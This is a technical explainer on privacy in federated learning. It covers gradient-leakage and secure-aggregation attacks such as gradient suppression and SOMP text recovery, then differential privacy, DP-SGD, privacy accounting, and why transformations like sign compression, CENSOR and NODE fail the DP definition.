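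A malicious server can defeat averaging without any colluding clients. In the gradient suppression attack that Pasquini and colleagues devised, the server sends the real model to one target and sends everyone else weights altered to make their gradients zero, so the sum is exactly the target's gradient. A second attack leaves almost no trace because it affects only a few weights, perhaps two among millions. The server alters the target's model so that these weights get a non-zero gradient only if the batch has a property the attacker chose, and it makes their gradients zero for the other clients. The server can then test whether a particular record is in the target's batch. Both attacks work with any number of clients and even with perfect cryptography, because the clients correctly compute and encrypt gradients for models the server has tampered with. However, the server must send different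 clients different models, which clients could detect by comparing what they received.

An honest-but-curious server can sometimes subtract the sum from one round from the sum of another instead. If clients A, B and C take part in one round and only A and B in the next, the difference between the two sums reveals something about C. The match is inexact because the model and the batches have changed, but over many rounds the server collects many such equations. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) attributes leakage across rounds partly to these changes in which clients take part. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) found that attackers infer membership more accurately if they separate out only the features of the update that their attack uses, rather than trying to recover the whole update. Such attacks need clients who take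 part repeatedly, but Pasquini and colleagues note that in large deployments a client will probably take part only once.

### When the records are alike

An attacker can use subtraction to recover what is particular to one client. Averaging can also expose what the records in a batch have in common, and a bigger batch makes this easier for the attacker.

Suppose a gradient entry averages +0.1 for women's records and −0.1 for men's, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. An attacker who sees the entry for one record and guesses the person's sex from its sign will be right about 54% of the time. Averaging over a batch of records from the same group makes the guess more accurate, because it cancels differences between the records but keeps the trait they share. With 100 records, the expected value of the averaged entry is still +0.1 or −0.1, but its standard deviation falls to 0.1, and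 the guess is right about 84% of the time. With 400 records, it is right about 98% of the time.

Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in practice in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning*. They used auxiliary data to train four kinds of attack, which inferred a sensitive attribute, a property missing from the records, the share of records with some property, or the user's identity. All four improved as the batch grew. On US census records in batches of 16, an attacker who observed several rounds inferred gender with a score of 0.99, even though the records had no gender column. The score is the chance that the attack ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

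These results seem to contradict Elkordy and colleagues' bound, which falls as batches grow, but the two studies make different assumptions about the data. Elkordy and colleagues gave every client the same distribution, so no client had a distinctive trait to reveal. In most of Li and colleagues' tests, every record in the batch shared the sensitive trait. That is realistic for a phone, whose recordings mostly come from one speaker, but much less so for a general hospital.

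The result is also more relevant to large batches than to secure aggregation. If the server sees only a sum over many clients, half of them women, it learns the make-up of the group but not the gender of any one client. A group whose members all share the trait, such as the patients of several fertility clinics, would get no such protection.

### Can other clients' updates serve as noise?

Clients usually compute their updates from randomly chosen batches, so the sum of the updates is random even without added noise. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (Zhang, Ezzeldin and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this randomness could be enough for differential privacy. For it to be enough, the other clients' randomness must be independent of the protected client's update, and that update must lie in the span of the others' updates, meaning everything they can produce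 by scaling and adding.

A case with four clients shows why the second condition matters. The last quarter of the entries is zero in the first three clients' updates but not in the fourth's, so those entries of the sum come from the fourth client alone. If one of that client's records changes, these entries change too, and the server can tell the original dataset from the changed one with certainty. Adding more clients like the first three would not prevent this.

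Zhang, Ezzeldin and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose a new record's gradient lies outside the span of all the clients' existing gradients. Whenever a batch includes that record, the sum of its gradients also lies outside that span, which was impossible without the record. No finite ε can account for an output that is possible with one dataset but impossible with its neighbour, so δ must be at least the probability that the batch includes the record. For batches of 32 from 500 records, that probability is 6.4%, whereas researchers typically want a δ of about 0.001%.

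The span condition is necessary but not sufficient. For example, every other client's update might be a random whole number, while yours is 0.3 or 0.7 depending on one record. All the updates lie on the same line, so they satisfy the condition, but the digit after the decimal point in the sum still reveals your record. Ordinary batch sampling has the same weakness. There are only finitely many possible batches, so the sum can take only finitely many values, and changing one record usually changes which values are possible.

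The other clients' updates can provide a guarantee under stronger assumptions. Zhang, Ezzeldin and colleagues have each client weight its records' gradients by random Gaussian amounts instead of picking a batch. If this randomness covers every direction in which the model can change, they can prove a finite ε, which shrinks as more clients join. But a client with 1,000 records can produce randomness in at most 1,000 directions, so fifty such clients cover at most 50,000, and a modern network has millions of weights. Gradients may stay within a much smaller space, but the server would need to see the individual gradients that secure aggregation hides to check this.

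They also tried adding noise only in the directions that lacked it. With 50 clients and handwritten digits, this gave better accuracy than ordinary batches with noise in every direction, at the same level of privacy. It still did worse than computing gradients on all the data and adding noise in every direction, which is also simpler. They conclude that the conditions for going without added noise almost never hold in practice. Ngo and colleagues similarly conclude from membership inference that adding other independent updates to an update with many dimensions does not easily hide it.

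The final result could expose people even if the server learned nothing else. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes institutions that use secure aggregation to find shared patterns in donors' immune cells. Donors whose data helped produce the published patterns tend to fit them more closely than outsiders do, and an attacker who holds a donor's data can measure the fit.

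### Recovering text from an average

An attacker who doesn't know the other contributions can try to guess them. The attack SOMP, by Li and Li, does this for text. An honest-but-curious server sees the mean gradient of one client's batch and proceeds in three stages:

1. It scores every word in the vocabulary by how well its vector fits the gradient of the model's first layer, and keeps the best few thousand candidates.
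2. It assembles these words into many candidate sentences, favouring ones that fit the gradient of the second layer and read fluently.
3. It computes the gradient of each candidate sentence, picks the one most closely aligned with the observed gradient, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with what is left.

The last stage is the subtraction attack, except that the attacker guesses the other sentences in the batch instead of knowing them. It works because the mean combines only 16 gradients, and few other sets of sentences would produce the same mean. Li and Li found that removing this stage weakened the full attack more than removing any other part, especially for large batches.

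On long film reviews with GPT-J-6B, SOMP's ROUGE scores for batches of 4, 8 and 16 were 89.3, 73.5 and 76.4. DAGER, an earlier attack, scored 58.4, 39.2 and 31.6. DAGER works almost perfectly on a single long review, so its lower scores here were due to mixing. Mixing seemed to protect the reviews until SOMP, a better attack, recovered much more of their text.

Li and Li did not test secure aggregation, but in FedSGD it would protect the texts less than one might expect. If eight clients each average the gradients of 16 texts, the mean of their updates is the mean gradient of all 128 texts, which is what a single client with a batch of 128 would send. SOMP still recovered some meaningful text at that batch size. The server would no longer know which client wrote which text, unless the text identified its author, as messages containing names and addresses often do. Aggregating over many thousands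 of clients would produce a batch far larger than any SOMP has handled.

Words are particularly easy to separate because the vocabulary is known. Suppose it has three words, with the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the average of two of them is (0.5, 0, 0.5), they must be the first and the third. *MineGrad* (2026) uses this to attack fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole model. The attack recovers the average word vector at each position in the text from the aggregated gradient. It then compares that average with every word in the vocabulary and selects the best matches, one for each text in the batch.

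Noise weakened SOMP much more than averaging did. In a test on single short reviews with the smaller model GPT-2, SOMP scored 78.1 for matching individual words when the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.00001. With noise 50 times larger, it scored 9.6. The test used no clipping or privacy accounting, so it gives no ε.

### Averaging over local steps

A client that takes several training steps before it replies is also averaging, over steps. This weakens the matching attacks on images but seems to protect text less. Li and Li trained GPT-2 on short film reviews for 2 to 20 local epochs before sending the update to the server. The score for matching individual words was 99.1 after 2 epochs and 95.7 after 20, and it never fell below 93 in their settings. Their highest learning rate was 0.0001, so the weights may not have moved far from their starting point, which would have helped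 the attacker.

In some algorithms, an observer can reconstruct the hidden steps exactly. Maithripala, Qiu and Lin (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Differentially Private Gradient Tracking for Distributed Optimization via Local Updates*, studied a network without a server. Each participant keeps a current solution x and a running estimate y of the network's average gradient, and sends both to its neighbours at every second step. The step in between is private, or so it seems. It has the form

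x_new = x_old − α · y,  which gives  y = (x_old − x_new) / α

where α is the step size. The observer can work out x_old from the last exchange and sees x_new at the next one. If x goes from 2.0 to 1.7 and α is 0.1, then y was 3. From y and the earlier messages, the observer can calculate each participant's gradient at that step, and then at every other step.

The proof requires an observer who sees every participant's messages and knows the starting point, the step size and the weights that participants give to their neighbours. It covers only one hidden step at a time. After ten hidden steps in FedAvg, the server can compute only the sum of the ten gradients, and many different sets of ten have the same sum. Secure aggregation would also block the attack. But the result rules out the general claim that a gradient is safe because nobody transmitted it.

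### Averaging compared with rescaling

Averaging is a limited defence, but it doesn't distort training, whereas nonlinear rescaling can reverse the direction of a step. Suppose three clients have gradients of 3, −1 and −1 for some weight. Their mean is +1/3, so training should lower the weight. If the clients send only signs, the server receives 1, −1 and −1, whose mean is −1/3, and it raises the weight instead. Clipping each gradient to a size of 1 or dividing each by its norm also gives −1/3, and tanh gives about −0.18. All of these give the client with the large gradient little or no more influence than either of the others.

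This kind of distortion doesn't always harm the model. Li and colleagues found that a classifier trained on census data performed as well with signs as with full gradients. Rescaling also has one advantage over a plain mean because it limits each client's influence. A single client can move a plain mean by any amount if its gradient is large enough, but can move a mean of n signs by at most 2/n.

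Even when each client's influence on the mean is limited, an attacker who knows what the other clients sent can subtract it. If the other two clients sent −1, the attacker multiplies the mean of −1/3 by three, adds 2, and learns that the remaining client sent +1. This reveals the exact sign of the gradient, though not its size, and a real update contains millions of signs. If the attacker also knows the rest of that client's batch, they can compute the signs with and without a particular record and see which version the client sent.

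## The case for differential privacy

An attacker can use subtraction against averages and signs because the same data always produce the same update. Under differential privacy, the client makes its update random, so that what the attacker sees could have come from the data with or without any one record. The number ε limits how strongly the evidence can favour one possibility over the other.

### The definition

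Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, illustrate differential privacy with a survey method from 1965. Researchers ask a sensitive question, and each person privately flips a coin before answering. If it lands tails, they tell the truth. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. People with the sensitive trait then say yes three quarters of the time, and everyone else says yes a quarter of the time. A yes doesn't prove that the person has the trait, but the researchers can still estimate how many people do. If 300 of 1,000 people have the trait, about 225 + 175 = 400 will say yes, and the researchers can work back from 400 to 300.

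A *mechanism* M is any randomised procedure that turns a dataset into an output, such as a survey answer, a noisy update or a trained model. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality means that changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε and then add at most δ. It must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so it limits decreases as well as increases. In the survey, changing one person's true answer changes the probability of a yes by a factor of three, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and δ = 0. An ε of 0.5 allows a factor of about 1.65, and an ε of 8 allows nearly 3,000.

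The δ term permits rare failures, so it has to be very small. A procedure that publishes each record in full with probability δ and otherwise ignores the data satisfies the definition even with ε = 0. With a million records and a δ of one in a million, it exposes one person on average. Fioretto and colleagues therefore advise setting δ well below one divided by the number of records.

Neighbouring datasets differ in one protected unit, but researchers define "differ" in two ways. Either one dataset has an extra record, or both have the same number of records and one record has different contents. The second change is equivalent to removing one record and adding another, so it can have twice the effect.

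Differential privacy is not meant to hide facts about whole populations. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, insurers may charge smokers more. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, do not count this as a loss of privacy, because the study would have had the same result without any particular smoker. For the same reason, a guarantee for single records may not stop a server from learning that a batch came mostly from women.

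### How much an attacker can infer

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let D contain the target record and let D′ be the same dataset without it. Any attack, however clever, answers "member" for some outputs and "non-member" for the rest. Call the first set S. The true positive rate is then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] and the false positive rate is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], so the definition becomes

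true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

*That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) uses this bound to relate the success of real attacks to ε. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can have a true positive rate of at most 0.166%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

Applying the same argument to the outputs that lead to "non-member" gives a second bound. Together, the two bounds imply that if the record is equally likely to be in or out, nobody can guess correctly more than about 62% of the time at this ε. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proved that the two bounds are equivalent to the original definition, so differential privacy can equally be defined as a limit on the error rates of tests. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) recommends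 this interpretation to people with a background in statistics.

The probabilities come only from the mechanism's randomness. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) stress in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that the bound therefore holds for every dataset and target record, including the most unusual record.

Differential privacy limits reconstruction in a similar way. Now let S be the set of outputs from which an attacker produces a recognisable copy of the record. If the record was never in the data, the attacker can succeed only by guessing. If guessing succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, then at the same ε and δ the attack succeeds at most about 1.75 times in 10,000 when the record is in the data.

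### Attackers with more knowledge or better methods

The guarantee of differential privacy does not depend on what the attacker knows. The definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, so the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows every record except the target's. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), which introduced DP-SGD, even allows for an attacker who supplied those other records. Such an attacker can subtract everyone else's gradients from a noisy sum, but this leaves the target's gradient plus all of the noise.

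Differential privacy holds even if the attacker also knows the algorithm, the clipping bound and the amount of noise, though not the random draw, and however much computing power the attacker has. Much of cryptography is secure only because nobody knows a fast way to solve certain problems. Van Dijk and Nguyen (2023) point out in *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* that differential privacy needs no such assumption, because it limits how much information the output contains rather than relying on that information being hard to extract.

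Later processing cannot weaken the guarantee. Suppose someone applies a function h to the output M(D), and let T be any set of results. Then h(M(D)) falls in T exactly when M(D) falls in the set of outputs that h maps into T, and the definition already bounds the probability of that set. Gradient inversion is a function of this kind, and so is any future attack. The server can also average, round or train on the noisy updates without further loss of privacy.

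However, h must not use the private data again. If a client generated twenty noisy updates and sent the one with the lowest loss on its own records, the choice would depend on those records and could reveal something about them.

### How much noise hides one record

The amount of noise depends on the *sensitivity* of the released quantity, which is the largest change that one protected unit can make to it. A gradient can be arbitrarily long, so a sum of raw gradients has no finite sensitivity. If the client first clips every record's gradient to a length of at most 1, adding or removing a record changes the sum by at most 1.

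The Gaussian mechanism adds an independent draw from a bell curve to every entry of the sum. For a sensitivity Δ, the classical formula for its standard deviation is

Δ · √(2 ln(1.25 / δ)) / ε

If Δ = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, then 1.25/δ is 125,000. The natural logarithm of 125,000 is about 11.74, the square root of twice that is 4.84, and dividing by ε gives a noise standard deviation of 9.7.

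Suppose the noise added to (0.18, 0.37, 0.91), the clipped gradient of the record (2, 5), is (−4.1, 12.6, 7.3). The server receives roughly (−3.92, 12.97, 8.21), and dividing the last two numbers by the first gives (−3.3, −2.1) instead of (2, 5). More importantly, a client without this record would have been nearly as likely to send the same three numbers.

The classical formula is valid only for ε below 1, and it requires more noise than necessary. Balle and Wang (2018) calculated the exact amount needed in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* and found that using it reduces the noise variance by at least a third. In the example above, a standard deviation of about 7 is enough.

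Noise of 9.7 is much larger than a single gradient of length 1, but the client adds it only once, to the sum of the gradients. Dividing that sum by the number of records also divides the noise. The table shows the noise that remains in the average gradient, whose length is at most 1.

| Records in the sum | Noise in each entry of the average | Total length of the noise with one million weights |
|---|---|---|
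| 1 | 9.7 | 9,700 |
| 100 | 0.097 | 97 |
| 10,000 | 0.00097 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000097 | 0.0097 |

Large models can be trained with more noise, and therefore smaller batches, than the last column suggests, because almost all of the noise points in directions unrelated to the gradient. The noise along the gradient is only as large as the middle column shows. The noise also averages to zero over many steps, while the gradients tend to reinforce each other. Small batches are still a serious problem for differential privacy, and a client with a few dozen records cannot avoid them.

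### DP-SGD step by step

It might seem simpler to train normally and add noise to the finished model. Abadi and colleagues rejected this because nobody has a useful bound on how much one record can change the final weights of a neural network. Noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. They bound each record's influence at every training step instead. With clipping norm C, noise multiplier σ and expected batch size L, each step of DP-SGD works like this:

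1. Pick a random batch by including each record independently with probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for every record in the batch.
3. Clip each one: ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry.
5. Divide by L and move the weights a small step against the result.
6. Update the running total of privacy loss, and stop when it reaches the chosen limit.

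With C = 1 and σ = 9.7, the fourth step is the release calculated above. The procedure has changed little in ten years, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) gives the same formulas.

*How to DP-fy ML* (2023) emphasises that clipping has to come before averaging. If a client averages 10,000 gradients and then clips the average to length 1, a single record with a huge gradient could reverse the direction of the clipped average, a change of 2. If the client clips each gradient to length 1 first, the same record can move the average by only about 0.0001. Clipping each gradient is slower, because ordinary software computes the gradient of a whole batch at once, and computing one per record is the slowest part of DP-SGD.

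Details that look harmless can also break the proof. Random batch sizes matter because if every batch has the same size, another record takes the place of any record removed. The sum can then change by 2C, which doubles the noise required. Van Dijk and Nguyen also rule out batch normalisation, which rescales each record's features using the average of the batch. One record would therefore affect all the other gradients, and clipping them separately would no longer limit its influence to C.

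### How losses add up over training

Each round releases more information. If δ is zero and the noise is independent between rounds, the probability of two particular outputs is the product of their probabilities. One record can change the first probability by a factor of up to e^ε₁ and the second by up to e^ε₂. The product can therefore change by up to e^(ε₁ + ε₂), so the losses add. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares this to dividing a fixed budget, where giving more to one part of a system makes that part more accurate but leaves less for the others. After k rounds at (ε, δ), the simple total is (kε, kδ). For 100 rounds of the release above, that gives ε = 50, which guarantees almost nothing.

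Fortunately, the simple total is far too pessimistic. It assumes that every round produces the most revealing output possible. In reality the noise sometimes points the attacker towards the wrong dataset, and these errors partly cancel the genuine evidence. Kairouz and colleagues quote an earlier theorem under which the total is at most

ε · √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

in exchange for a small extra failure probability δ′. For small ε the first term dominates, and it grows with the square root of k. With 10,000 rounds at ε = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.00001, the simple total is 100 and this one is about 5.8.

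The calculation can be exact for Gaussian noise. Results described by van Dijk and Nguyen imply that 100 releases, each with noise of 9.7, reveal as much as one release with noise of 0.97. At δ = 0.00001, the total ε is then about 4.5 instead of 50.

Random batches help further. If a record has a 1% chance of entering each batch, about 99% of the rounds reveal nothing about it, provided that the attacker can't tell which rounds used it. Abadi and colleagues developed an accounting method that uses both the Gaussian noise and the sampling. For 10,000 steps at that sampling rate, with a noise multiplier of 4 and δ = 0.00001, they calculated an ε of about 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier theorem.

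So ε is an upper limit on the privacy loss, and its value depends partly on the accounting method used to calculate it. Erlingsson and colleagues show that, for the same classifier trained with the same noise, simple addition gives an ε of 8,421 and a modern method gives 10. Both limits are correct, and the model is equally private in both cases. A reported ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the accounting method.

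### Rescaling limits the influence, and noise hides it

Clipping is a form of nonlinear rescaling, so differential privacy relies on one of the transformations that clients use to obfuscate gradients. But differential privacy uses clipping or normalisation to limit how far one record can move the result, and then adds noise to hide a movement of that size.

Fed-α-NormEC, a method that Shulgin, Malinovsky and colleagues (2025), in *First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL*, introduced, shows this clearly. Instead of clipping, it uses a smooth form of normalisation:

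Norm_α(v) = v / (α + ‖v‖)

For positive α, the normalised vector has length less than 1, however long v is. By itself, normalisation hides nothing. With α = 1, the gradient (0.3, 0.6, 1.5) becomes (0.11, 0.23, 0.57), and dividing the second and third entries by the first still gives (2, 5). A server could even recover the original length, which is αn / (1 − n) if the normalised vector has length n.

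In each round of Fed-α-NormEC, a client takes one or more local training steps and divides the resulting change in the weights by a step size to get a scaled update u. It also keeps a memory vector m, its running estimate of u. It then

1. computes Norm_α(u − m);
2. adds β times this vector to its memory, where β controls how fast the memory changes;
3. adds Gaussian noise to the vector and sends it, if the client is taking part in that round.

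The memory is meant to reduce the distortion from rescaling, which reversed the sign of the mean for the gradients 3, −1 and −1. When the memory is close to the current update, the difference u − m is short, and for vectors much shorter than α the operator nearly divides by α. Dividing by a constant preserves sums, so little distortion remains. DP-SGD has the same distortion problem before it adds any noise. Shulgin and colleagues cite a proof that federated averaging with clipped updates can miss the minimum of a simple quadratic loss.

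A larger α also reduces distortion directly, but it makes the gradients smaller relative to the noise. With α = 1, the three gradients become 0.75, −0.5 and −0.5, and their sum still has the wrong sign. With α = 10, they become about 0.23, −0.09 and −0.09, and their sum is positive again. The noise has to stay the same size in both cases because the sensitivity bound is still 1.

Shulgin and colleagues prove that the method converges without assuming that gradients are bounded or that clients have similar data, although an error term remains. In their tests on CIFAR-10, it reached about 70% accuracy after 300 rounds at a nominal ε of 8. The noise formula for those tests differs from the one in the theory by an extra factor of β and a missing constant, so it's unclear whether the runs achieved ε = 8.

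A gradient inversion experiment also suggests that the protection comes from the noise. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, attacked image classifiers and found that DP-SGD greatly reduced what the attacker could reconstruct, with a moderate drop in accuracy. A variant based on explicit regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss, kept accuracy high but failed to stop the attack.

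### Who adds the noise

Whom the noise protects against depends on where it is added. With central noise, clients send exact updates to a server they trust, and the server adds noise before releasing the model. This protects clients from anyone who sees the model, but not from the server. With local noise, each client adds noise to its update before sending it, so it doesn't have to trust the server.

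Adding noise on each client leaves much more noise in the average than adding it on a trusted server. Suppose 1,000 clients each clip their update to length 1, and the goal is again ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 for one round. A trusted server adds noise of 9.7 to each entry of the sum, which leaves noise of 0.0097 in each entry of the average. If every client adds noise of 9.7 instead, the noise in the sum is about 307, because independent noise grows with the square root of the number of clients. The noise in the average is then 0.307, about 32 times as much as with a trusted server.

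Secure aggregation is a compromise. Each client adds noise of only 0.307, which is too little to protect its own update, but the server sees only the sum, where the total noise is 9.7. This works only if enough clients follow the protocol. If half of them reveal their noise to the server, the remaining noise drops to about 6.9, so clients need to add somewhat more from the start.

Where noise is added also affects how much random sampling can reduce the noise required. In Fed-α-NormEC, each client takes part with some probability, and the method uses less noise because an observer is uncertain who took part. A server that receives messages directly from the clients knows who took part. The reduction is therefore justified only for observers who see just the combined result, even though the clients add the noise themselves.

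### Protecting a record or a client

Clients must also decide what counts as one protected unit. Record-level protection clips each record's gradient and hides whether any one record was in the data. Client-level protection clips the client's whole update, as Fed-α-NormEC does, and hides the client's entire dataset.

Record-level and client-level protection differ greatly when one person contributes many records. With δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for a group of k records. If someone has 200 photographs on their phone, an ε of 0.5 per photograph allows an ε of 100 for the person, which is no meaningful protection. Client-level protection is therefore the natural choice for phones.

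Hospitals are different because each client holds records from thousands of patients. Client-level protection would hide whether a hospital took part, which may not be a secret. It would also need far more noise, since the average would be over a handful of hospitals instead of thousands of patients. With 20 clients, even central noise of 9.7 leaves noise of 0.48 in every entry of the average. Record-level protection suits hospitals better, as long as all of one patient's data count as a single record.

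## Can a nonlinear transformation satisfy the definition?

A nonlinear transformation can satisfy the definition of differential privacy if it is random and neighbouring datasets produce every output with similar probabilities. A deterministic transformation satisfies it only if its output does not depend on the data. Some random transformations, including CENSOR and NODE, do not satisfy it either.

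### Fixed transformations

Suppose φ is a fixed function, and two neighbouring datasets D and D′ have gradients g and g′. If φ(g) and φ(g′) differ, let S contain the single output φ(g). A client holding D sends this output with probability 1, and a client holding D′ sends it with probability 0. The definition then requires

1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ

so δ must be 1, however large ε is. Every procedure satisfies the definition with δ = 1, including one that publishes all the data, so this guarantees nothing.

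φ can avoid this only by giving the same output on every pair of neighbouring datasets. But it's possible to turn any dataset into any other by removing its records one at a time and then adding the other dataset's records one at a time. Each step leads to a neighbouring dataset, so the output can never change along the way. A fixed transformation with δ below 1 therefore sends the same thing whatever the data.

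It is reasonable to reject a transformation because two outputs differ in the ninth decimal place, since Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that needs only such a difference. An attacker who suspects that a record comes from a known collection can compute the gradient of every record in it and see which one matches the client's. When the client sends φ(g), the attacker applies φ to each candidate's gradient before comparing. Soteria's pruning does not protect against this attack, because the model and the image together determine which entries it deletes.

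In the earlier example, where the record (2, 5) has gradient (0.3, 0.6, 1.5), the server can undo tanh and recover the record. Tanh does lose some information about very large entries, since a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers stores the tanh of anything above about 9 as exactly 1, but few gradient entries are that large.

In this example, dividing by the norm also leaves x = (2, 5) recoverable, because it removes only the gradient's length, 1.64. Removing the length hides some information about the label. The same inputs with a different label and a bias gradient of 0.1 would have given the gradient (0.1, 0.2, 0.5), which has the same normalised form.

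Sending only the signs hides more, because the server receives (1, 1, 1), which fits any record with two positive inputs. Suppose the client adds a second record, (4, 1), with a bias gradient of −0.2. Its full gradient is (−0.2, −0.8, −0.2), so the total becomes (0.1, −0.2, 1.3) and the signs become (1, −1, 1). The middle sign is always positive without the second record and always negative with it, so an attacker who knows the first record can tell which of the two datasets the client holds, though not necessarily what the second record contains.

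Top-k pruning, clipping, rounding to a fixed grid and the truncation in SVDefense fail for the same reason. Keeping φ secret helps only if the client chooses it at random and the randomness hides the private information. If the client multiplies its gradient by a secret random number, the server can still divide one entry by another, which cancels the random number, and get (2, 5).

Picking batches at random can lower the required δ to the chance that a batch includes the revealing record. But with a 1% chance per round, the client still has a 63% chance of exposing the record at least once in 100 rounds.

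### Random rounding

Many compression methods round at random so that the errors cancel out over many clients. Suppose a gradient entry g lies between 0 and 1, and the client rounds it up to 1 with probability g and otherwise down to 0. The rounded value is g on average, so the server can still estimate the mean across clients.

This rounding isn't differentially private for any useful δ, even though it is random and discards nearly all the detail in g. If g is 0, the client never sends 1. If one more record raises g to 0.2, the client sends 1 with probability 0.2. An output of 1 then proves that the record is present, so δ must be at least 0.2.

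The problem gets worse when the record changes more entries. If it raises 20 entries from 0 to 0.2 and the client rounds each one independently, the probability that at least one comes out as 1 is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 98.8%. A model with a million weights gives an attacker many more chances to see a 1.

A finer grid doesn't help, because it makes neighbouring gradients more likely to fall in different intervals. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with grid points 0.1 apart. A value between 0.2 and 0.3 always becomes 0.2 or 0.3, and a value between 0.4 and 0.5 always becomes 0.4 or 0.5. The server can tell these apart every time, so δ is 1.

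Yan and colleagues fix this by adding binomial noise, which is the number of heads in m coin tosses, measured in grid steps. The level of privacy depends on m. With one toss, 0.25 can become 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, and 0.45 can become 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. Both values can now produce 0.4, but 0.25 still becomes 0.2 or 0.3 three quarters of the time, which 0.45 never does, so δ is at least 0.75.

For more than about ten tosses, they give the bound

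ε = 6.4 · d · s · L / (|D|² · √m · δ)

for one round, where d is the number of weights, s the number of grid steps between zero and the clipping limit, L the batch size and |D| the number of records. With 10,000 records, batches of 100, ten grid steps, 100 tosses and δ = 0.00001, this gives an ε of 0.64 for a model with a single weight. The bound grows in proportion to the number of weights, so for a million weights it is 640,000. The method may be more private than this, but the bound doesn't establish any useful protection for a neural network.

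### Noise that depends on the gradient

CENSOR replaces each layer's gradient with a random vector at right angles to it. There are a vast number of such vectors, but they all lie in a hyperplane that depends on the data.

Suppose two neighbouring datasets have gradients g and g′ that are not parallel. Let S be the hyperplane of vectors orthogonal to g. An orthogonal update computed from g always lies in S. One computed from g′ is a random vector in a different hyperplane, so it has zero probability of lying in S, and δ is again 1. Trying 20 vectors and choosing the best doesn't change this, because all 20 lie in the same hyperplane. An attacker can also recognise g itself, which the client sends if every attempt fails.

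For the gradient (0.3, 0.6, 1.5), CENSOR might send (1.47, −0.735, 0). An attacker who correctly guesses the record (2, 5) can compute its gradient, take the inner product with this update, and get 0.441 − 0.441 = 0. A wrong candidate with gradient (0.1, 0.4, 0.1) gives −0.147. In practice, rounding makes the correct candidate's value close to zero instead of exactly zero. But in a layer with a million weights, the cosine between a wrong candidate's gradient and the update is typically about 0.001, far larger than the rounding error.

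Reconstructing an image is much harder than testing a candidate. CENSOR also gives the update the same length as the gradient, so the attacker gets two equations per layer, one for the direction and one for the length. An 18-layer network therefore gives a few dozen equations, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 unknown numbers. Zhang and colleagues are therefore probably right that CENSOR removes most of what reconstruction needs. The proof applies to CENSOR as they published it. With the error that Ren and Zhang reported in its defence function, the outputs would not lie in the hyperplane, though they could leak information in other ways.

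NODE keeps the gradient and adds noise at right angles to it, so its outputs are not orthogonal to g. It fails because of its length. The angle θ between the gradient and the update is fixed, so

‖update‖ = ‖g‖ / cos θ

With the recommended cosine of 0.1, the update is exactly ten times as long as the gradient. For the gradient (0.3, 0.6, 1.5), the update has length 16.4, whatever noise the client draws. If a neighbouring dataset has a gradient of length 1.7, its update has length 17. The server can compute the update's length, which is a fixed function of the data, so the proof for fixed transformations applies and δ is 1.

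Ren and Zhang use this same relation in their convergence proof, so the property that makes NODE accurate also makes the gradient's length visible.

Replacing NODE's noise with Gaussian noise wouldn't solve this problem if the noise still scaled with the gradient's length. Suppose a client with a million weights adds noise to each entry with a standard deviation of ten times the gradient's length. If the gradient has length 1, the standard deviation is 10, and the update's length is about 10,000, give or take 7. If one record makes the gradient 1% longer, the update's length rises to about 10,100. That difference is 14 times the random variation, so the server can almost always tell the two cases apart, even though the noise hides every individual entry.

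Noise with a fixed standard deviation of 10 would give an ε of about 0.5 in one round for a gradient clipped to length 1. Making the scale of the noise depend on the data removes that guarantee, even though the noise is no smaller. The scale can safely depend on the data, but it usually has to be chosen with another differentially private mechanism, whose privacy loss also counts.

### Rounding that does satisfy the definition

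A small change repairs the random rounding. Instead of rounding g up with probability g, the client rounds it up with probability

1/4 + g/2

This probability lies between 1/4 and 3/4 for every g from 0 to 1, and so does the probability of rounding down. No change in g can multiply either probability by more than three, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and δ = 0. The limits of 1/4 and 3/4 are the same probabilities as in the coin-flip survey. The transformation is as nonlinear as the sign function and sends only one bit.

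The server can still estimate the average gradient by counting each 1 as 1.5 and each 0 as −0.5, which gives g on average. Individual results are very noisy, with a standard deviation of up to 1, compared with at most 0.5 for the unrepaired rounding. Over 1,000 clients, the error in the average falls to about 0.03.

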